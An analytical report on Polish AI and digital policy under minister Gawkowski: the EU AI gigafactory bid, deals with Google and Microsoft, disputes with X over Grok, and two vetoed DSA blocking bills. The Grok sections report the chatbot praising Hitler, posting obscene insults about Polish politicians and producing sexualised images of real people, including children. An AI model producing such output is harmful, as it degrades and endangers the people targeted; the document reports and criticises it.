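The gigafactory is the ministry's largest project and the one that has changed the most. Standerski has run it from the start. He compared it to Stargate, the American data-centre project. He said companies would use it to train advanced models for whole industries, while a centre like the one in Poznań would adapt models for particular firms.

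Poland sent the European Commission a preliminary application on 20 June 2025 for a project with Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia. It was one of 76 from across the EU. Standerski thought only about 30 were serious and about 15 would remain at the end to compete for roughly six places.

A call for partners that summer drew 275 applications, 148 of them from Poland and 72 from Lithuania. The call was open to universities and other organisations as well as companies, so the applicants may not all have been companies, though they are often described that way. The ministry sorted them into seven groups and did not expect money from three. Nobody had yet asked applicants in the other four how much they would pay, so the total indicated interest more than investment.

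At that point the estimated cost was €3 billion. The Commission had first limited public money to 35%, then said it would pay up to 17% itself and leave governments freer to choose their own share. Standerski wanted to build a smaller version even if Brussels refused. He said private investment, on which Poland ranked second to last in the EU, kept him awake at night.

By July 2026 the ministry was no longer organising the bid. Under the new EU rules, private consortia design, pay for, build and run the gigafactories, and governments promise to be customers. Rzeczpospolita's *Europa buduje potęgę AI. Polska chce inwestycji wartej ponad 10 mld zł* (2026) reported that on 14 July the cabinet agreed to buy €100 million of AI services between 2028 and 2033 if the project goes ahead, with the EU adding the same amount. Gawkowski called the decision "extraordinary", according to Interia Biznes'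 *Gigafabryka AI w Polsce. "Dzisiaj wydarzyła się sprawa niebywała"* (2026).

Standerski described this as a contribution of more than PLN 400 million to the largest computing centre in Poland's history. It is separate from the PLN 400 million for Poznań, and it is a promise by the current government about future budgets. It also covers little of the risk, because the Polish and EU purchases together would equal at most about 8% of the more than PLN 10 billion (about €2.4 billion) that the ministry expects the project to cost. The share would be even smaller on the Commission's estimate of at least €4–5 billion per gigafactory, cited in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). The project now depends almost entirely on private investment, which was what worried Standerski most.

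Poland wants one of four medium-sized sites. It would begin with computing power equal to at least 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and grow to at least 75,000. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 75,000 would need over 50 megawatts before cooling and other equipment, and the whole site would need perhaps 100 megawatts. Standerski expected the site to be several times larger than any data centre in Poland, so he wanted a place that already had a strong grid. He liked the idea of Pomerania, where Poland plans a nuclear power plant, but the plant will come too late. He was wary of Bełchatów, the coal-power centre, because its future is uncertain.

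The partners have changed too. Standerski was discussing a joint project with the Czech government in August 2025, and on 3 September 2026 Poland and Czechia signed a memorandum in Prague. It allows for one shared project, two cooperating gigafactories, or a share for both countries in whichever project wins. Standerski preferred a gigafactory with one part in each country, according to netTG.pl's *Polska i Czechy mają porozumienie ws. gigafabryki AI* (2026). He also named Hungary, Slovakia, Croatia and Lithuania as partners that would use computing power from Poland, but not Latvia or Estonia, which had joined the original Baltic application.

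He had heard that three Polish consortia were preparing bids. netTG.pl's *Gigafabryka AI na Śląsku* (2026) reported in November that one project would be in Silesia, where the property company DL Invest Group has brought in the Silesian University of Technology as its scientific partner.

The EU opened its tender for AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026 and spoke of up to €10 billion in public money and another €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion of the EU's share was a firm commitment, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). In October the Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. The lack of bids alone was not a very bad sign, since companies often submit large bids at the last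 moment.

On 5 November, the organisers extended the deadline again for medium-sized sites, the category Poland is competing in. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that governments needed time to finish their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. The later of the two dates now listed is 4 February 2027. In July, according to Do Rzeczy's *Gigafabryka AI w Polsce?* (2026), the Polish ministry expected contracts in early 2027 and a launch in 2028, but both of those dates now look optimistic.

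### Google, Microsoft and the problem of dependence

While the ministry planned Polish infrastructure, the government also welcomed American companies. In Warsaw in February 2025, Tusk and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a memorandum on using AI in energy, cybersecurity and other fields. Google promised $5 million over five years for training in digital skills. Four days later Tusk and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft would spend PLN 2.8 billion (about $700 million) on its Polish data centres by mid-2026. Microsoft also agreed to work with the Polish military on cybersecurity.

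Tusk was the public face of both announcements, and Microsoft's military partner belonged to the defence ministry, so Gawkowski was at most a secondary figure. Google's sum is a small training budget, while Microsoft's is a large investment in buildings and machines that the company will own.

These deals are hard to reconcile with Gawkowski's wish for Poland to stop renting foreign technology. A Microsoft data centre in Poland can make services faster and keep data in the country, but American law can still require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. He made a similar complaint about Safe Harbour in 2018. The more Polish offices and firms build their work around one company's tools, the harder it is for them to switch.

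XYZ.pl asked Standerski whether he was tempted to let Google and Microsoft use the state's infrastructure. He replied that the companies had every right to their business model, but they designed products to suit as many customers as possible. He was sure that Microsoft would gladly connect its Copilot assistant to mObywatel and gain a huge user base. He preferred to build computing centres in Poland where a toy manufacturer or an accounting firm could commission tools for its own needs.

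He based this on what had happened with cloud computing. The share of Polish companies using it had jumped from the mid-twenties to around 50% in a year, but most had bought the same standard subscription, and he doubted that it had made them more productive. This is a good argument against relying only on big suppliers. It is a weaker answer to the problem of dependence, because a tailored product can still run on an American model and American chips. Some small firms will also do better with a cheap subscription than with a custom system they can't afford to maintain.

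The gigafactory would not end the dependence either. The ministry measures its size in Nvidia chips, and a private consortium would own it. Poland would gain a large centre on its own territory, under EU law, and some guaranteed computing time there. On 3 December 2026, Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reported that Poland was one of seven countries behind EFAI, a project to speed up European AI development and reduce reliance on the United States and China. Piotr Sankowski, who heads the institute behind ExtrAct, sits on EFAI's advisory committee.

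## How has he dealt with Grok, deepfakes and online platforms?

Most Poles see AI-made posts, pictures and videos on foreign platforms, over which a Polish minister has little direct power. Gawkowski has mostly asked the European Commission to act. He has also tried twice to pass a Polish law letting officials order platforms to block illegal content, but President Nawrocki vetoed it both times. His best-known dispute is with Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and whose platform X publishes its replies.

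### What Grok wrote in July 2025

Over the weekend of 5 July 2025, xAI instructed Grok to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, according to PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model*. Within days Grok was praising Hitler in English and producing obscene insults in Polish. Notes from Poland reported that one post, which had more than 880,000 views before it disappeared, called Tusk a traitor who had sold Poland to Germany and the EU. Other posts insulted Tusk's wife and Mateusz Morawiecki, a former Law and Justice prime minister. PAP reported that Grok also insulted the party's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, and Pope John Paul II.

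Users had provoked some of the worst replies. One had asked for the story of a crisis in Tusk's marriage in the style of a gangster film. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Such prompts don't clear xAI of blame, since looser instructions make a chatbot easier to provoke.

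Gawkowski responded on RMF FM radio on 9 July, saying that hate speech driven by algorithms was reaching a higher level and that "freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence", according to Reuters (2025). Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025) opens with that quotation.

He is right that a chatbot has no right to free speech, but rules on what it may write also restrict people, who do have that right. They include the person who asks for a rude joke about the prime minister and those who want to read it. His line is a better argument for holding xAI responsible for Grok's posts, which the company can't excuse as somebody else's opinion.

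On the same day he wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital policy, to ask for an investigation into a possible breach of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. He argued that the harm was "by design", according to Stieffatre's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. The letter also complained of replies full of swear words, many of them "defamatory", according to heise online's *Anti-Semitic attacks by X-KI Grok*. The first argument is much stronger, because the DSA requires X to assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it, while swearing at politicians doesn't in itself break the law.

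xAI deleted posts and said it would now block hate speech before Grok published it. The Commission called the company's representatives to a meeting on 15 July, according to Swindle (2025), in *Twitter AI’s Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting*. In September it sent X written questions that covered the antisemitic posts, as IT-Online reported. By November a Commission spokesman was calling Grok's output "appalling", according to Reuters' *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025). When The National (2025) asked xAI for a comment, the company emailed back three words: "Legacy media lies."

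The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for deceptive blue check marks, poor transparency about advertising and too little access to data for researchers, but the fine did not concern Grok.

### Could he block X?

In January 2025 Gawkowski said that suspending X was not an option, according to Radio Kraków's *10 miliardów postów zablokowanych na terenie Unii Europejskiej*. Six months later he told RMF FM that he was "not ruling anything out" if AI models on platforms broke ethical principles, as Polskie Radio's *Polish deputy PM backs €650m digital boost and weighs blocking X* (2025) reported. Brussels Signal's *Polish minister ponders X ban after expletive-ridden posts by Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2025) quotes him as saying that Poland had "mechanisms" that could stop X from operating.

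He could not lawfully use them on his own. Under the DSA, the Commission can order urgent interim measures against a very large platform. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for X is Ireland, can ask a court to restrict access temporarily. It can do so only if its other measures have failed and the breach continues, causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Insults to a prime minister clearly do not meet these conditions.

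Polish law gives him no easier route. In a 2023 reply to the human rights ombudsman, the prime minister's chancellery cited two powers to block content that endangers state security (KPRM, 2023). One was in a telecommunications law that Poland has since replaced, and the other is in the law on the security services. Neither allowed a chatbot to be blocked over its ethics.

*Why Europe Could Block X Over Grok Scandal But Probably Won't* (Bennett, 2026) considers the much more serious scandal over sexual images that followed. Owen Bennett, formerly of the British regulator Ofcom, thinks courts would probably refuse to block X even then. The EU's top court requires website blocks to be narrowly targeted so that people can still reach lawful information, and most of what is on X is lawful. Many users would also get round a block with a VPN, which disguises where they are.

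### The sexualised images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users discovered that Grok would "undress" people in photographs on request. It produced about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, according to DW's *Can the EU take on Musk over AI 'undressing' feature?* (2026). At least 23,000 showed children, according to a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, cited in Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

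X limited image generation to paying subscribers and then announced measures to stop all users from putting real people in revealing clothes, as PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'* reported. On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok.

Gawkowski wrote on X that the European Commission had opened the investigation at Poland's request, according to PAP's *Global big techs not exempt from EU digital laws, says Polish minister*. The Commission's announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), doesn't mention Poland. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* says the Commission prepared the case with the Irish regulator. Poland's letter of July 2025 was about abusive text, and by January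 several governments were demanding action over the images. The letter may have added some pressure, but Gawkowski claimed too much credit.

The Commission had still not decided the case by 3 December 2026. Suzanne Vergnolle found no mention of Grok in the three annual risk reports that X has filed under the DSA. In one, X rates the spread of child sexual abuse material on the platform as a "low risk item". Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules on AI or should enforce the ones it has.

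Gawkowski had made a similar point a year before the scandal. On 15 January 2025 he told European journalists in Warsaw that the problem was "having the courage to apply the DSA rules", according to Agence Europe's *Krzysztof Gawkowski believes European Commission must “firmly” apply ‘DSA’ regulation*. He also called for close cooperation with the United States, whoever led it. These two aims now conflict. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department asked in September 2026 to support X's court challenge to the €120 million fine.

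### Elections, fake campaigners and scam adverts

Gawkowski gave his strongest warnings about foreign interference before the presidential election of May and June 2025. His ministry ran a programme called Election Umbrella, which offered security training to campaign staff and encouraged people to report disinformation to NASK, a state research institute. On 6 May he said Russia was making an "unprecedented" attempt to interfere by combining false information with attacks on infrastructure.

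Tusk's party, Civic Platform, reported an attack on its computer systems in April and another on its websites two days before the first round of the election. Doppelganger, a Russian network that imitates news sites, spread material in Polish through fake accounts. AI makes such work cheaper, but hackers can overload a website without it, and Doppelganger was copying newspapers before chatbots became popular. Nobody has shown that any of this decided the election, which Nawrocki won by about 370,000 votes.

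In December 2025, Standerski asked the Commission, on the ministry's behalf, to investigate TikTok over AI-generated content that urged Poland to leave the EU. Seavon (2026) reports in *Poland’s DSA Veto Shows How National Politics Can Stall EU Tech Rules* that he wrote that the content threatened public order and the integrity of democratic processes. The Commission's spokesman told her that the Commission generally preferred companies to offer remedies, but could fine those that refused to engage.

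Wanting Poland to leave the EU is a lawful opinion, so the complaint depends on its evidence of deception. A regulator can reasonably object if somebody uses AI to invent supporters or hides that a video is artificial, whichever side the video takes. The EU's labelling duty for deepfakes, which KRiBSI's chair has promised to check, is a better basis for acting than a judgement about which messages threaten democracy.

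Deepfakes also help criminals steal money. In late August 2026 Gawkowski asked the European Commission to fine Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, €250 million over scam adverts. In Rzeczpospolita's *Ekspert* (2026), the technology lawyer Rafał Skibicki called this largely a political move but thought it could give the Commission new evidence. On 3 December the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed tactics such as AI-made adverts in which public figures seem to have profited from an investment (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The finding supports Gawkowski's complaint, although the Commission had opened the case in April 2024, more than two years before his request.

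In October 2026 Gawkowski said that platforms had acted on only 12% of 45,000 reports of disinformation in 2025, according to Money.pl's *Wicepremier nie gryzie się w język. Ujawnił, co robią internetowi giganci* (2026). The same month he called X a "hate platform" after its representatives skipped a meeting with him. He said that X had removed or restricted 20 of 57 reported items and done nothing about the rest, according to Do Rzeczy's *"Platforma hejterska" dobra do własnych wpisów?* (2026). That is 35%, nearly three times the rate he gave for platforms in general. The two figures may count different things, but they don't show that X is the worst at acting on reports. A report also doesn't prove that a post is illegal, and much disinformation is legal.

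### Two bills and two vetoes

The DSA required every EU country to name a national coordinator by 17 February 2024. Poland had only a temporary one, who could not take complaints from users, according to an appeal on ngo.pl (2026). In 2025 the Commission took Poland and four other countries to the EU's top court for failing to apply the DSA.

Gawkowski's first bill would have filled this gap, which was fairly uncontroversial. It also created a procedure for blocking individual posts, and the dispute was about that. Polskie Radio's *Polish digital minister urges swift signature of online content law* (2026) describes how it would have worked in the version that the Sejm passed in November 2025:

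1. A private person, the police, a prosecutor or certain other authorities ask for a block. The request usually goes to the head of UKE, the telecoms regulator, or to the broadcasting council if the post is on a video platform.
2. The post has to involve one of 27 offences. They include threats, incitement to suicide, praise of paedophilia, ethnic or religious hatred, and breach of copyright.
3. The author hears about the request from the service provider and has two days to respond.
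4. The regulator decides, and the author then has 14 days to challenge the decision in court.

In early January 2026 Gawkowski urged Nawrocki to sign the bill because of Grok's sexualised images. The bill could have helped some victims get a particular picture taken down, but it would not have made xAI fix Grok, because the procedure dealt with one item at a time.

Nawrocki vetoed it within days. He said the DSA was generally good but the government had "spoiled" it by adding the blocking procedure, according to EDRi's *President’s veto further delays the implementation of the DSA in Poland*. He called the procedure "administrative censorship" and compared it to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*.

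The ministry then split the coordinator and the blocking procedure into separate bills. Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2026), the ombudsman, noted that the two drafts largely repeated the vetoed law. Nawrocki signed the coordinator bill in late September, and the head of UKE could take on the role from 6 November, more than two and a half years after the EU's deadline. On 13 November he vetoed the blocking bill as "preventive censorship". He complained that officials' powers had grown in the last legislative stage, according to InternetUA's *Президент Польщі ветував законопроєкт про цифрові послуги* (2026).

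Gawkowski replied in Rzeczpospolita's *Polsce grożą kary za niewdrożenie DSA* (2026) that his ministry had made the changes requested by Zbigniew Bogucki, one of the president's ministers, including immediate enforcement in cases of paedophile crimes. If Nawrocki was objecting to these changes, he vetoed the bill partly because of something his own office had requested. Gawkowski now wants him to list in writing the articles he objects to, and plans to introduce a new bill in January 2027.

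He also said that because of the veto, UKE's head could do little more than forward complaints about Meta to Ireland. But the DSA itself gives Ireland and the Commission the main role in supervising Meta, and a Polish procedure for blocking individual posts would not have changed that.

### Is it censorship?

Under the 2025 bill, an official would have decided first, and a judge would have reviewed the case only if the author went to court. Many people won't hire a lawyer over one post, so some wrong decisions would have stood. Some of the 27 offences are also hard to judge, because the line between harsh criticism of a group and incitement to hatred is often unclear. Nawrocki objected that freedom of speech would depend on a clerk supervised by the prime minister. Even people who trust the present government have reason to ask how the next one would use the procedure, and Poland has a parliamentary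 election in 2027.

Gawkowski has made this objection more persuasive. In January 2025 he suggested withdrawing the licence of TV Republika, a conservative station, over its coverage of a charity, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish deputy PM suggests withdrawing conservative TV station’s licence* (2025). In October 2026 he told reporters that he needed the president's signature to hold the platforms "by the throat". In the interview after the second veto, he said that much extremist content came from the radical right and that Nawrocki was afraid it would disappear. If he wants people to trust the procedure as neutral, he shouldn't suggest that it will mainly remove content from his opponents' side.

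The government replies that the bill covered only content that was already illegal, and that MPs had added real protections. Dorota Głowacka, a lawyer at the Panoptykon Foundation, listed several for Seavon. The officials involved would have had to be politically independent, the regulator would have had to keep a public register of its decisions, and an appeal would have kept the post online until a judge ruled. The later blocking bill also contained a way to restore posts that platforms such as Facebook or X had wrongly removed, but the second veto stopped that too.

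Głowacka's view carries weight because she had criticised the early draft. She warned during the consultation that it could be used to silence critics, according to a record published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs. By January 2026 she thought the safeguards had greatly reduced the risk, and she called the first veto "purely political". In his 2018 book, Gawkowski had quoted her foundation's objections to website blocking.

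The censorship charge was fair against the early draft but is much weaker against the bill that Nawrocki first vetoed. Łakomiec and Grochowski (2026) ask in *Too Much Time on Minitrue* when Orwellian metaphors stop being useful. A procedure with a public register and a right of appeal is very different from the Ministry of Truth. The best remaining objection is that people whose content is blocked have to go to court themselves. Gawkowski could answer it in the January bill by requiring a judge to confirm every block within a few days, with immediate removal only for the clearest cases, such as sexual images of children. This would be slower and cost more, but it would fit his 2018 argument for court oversight.
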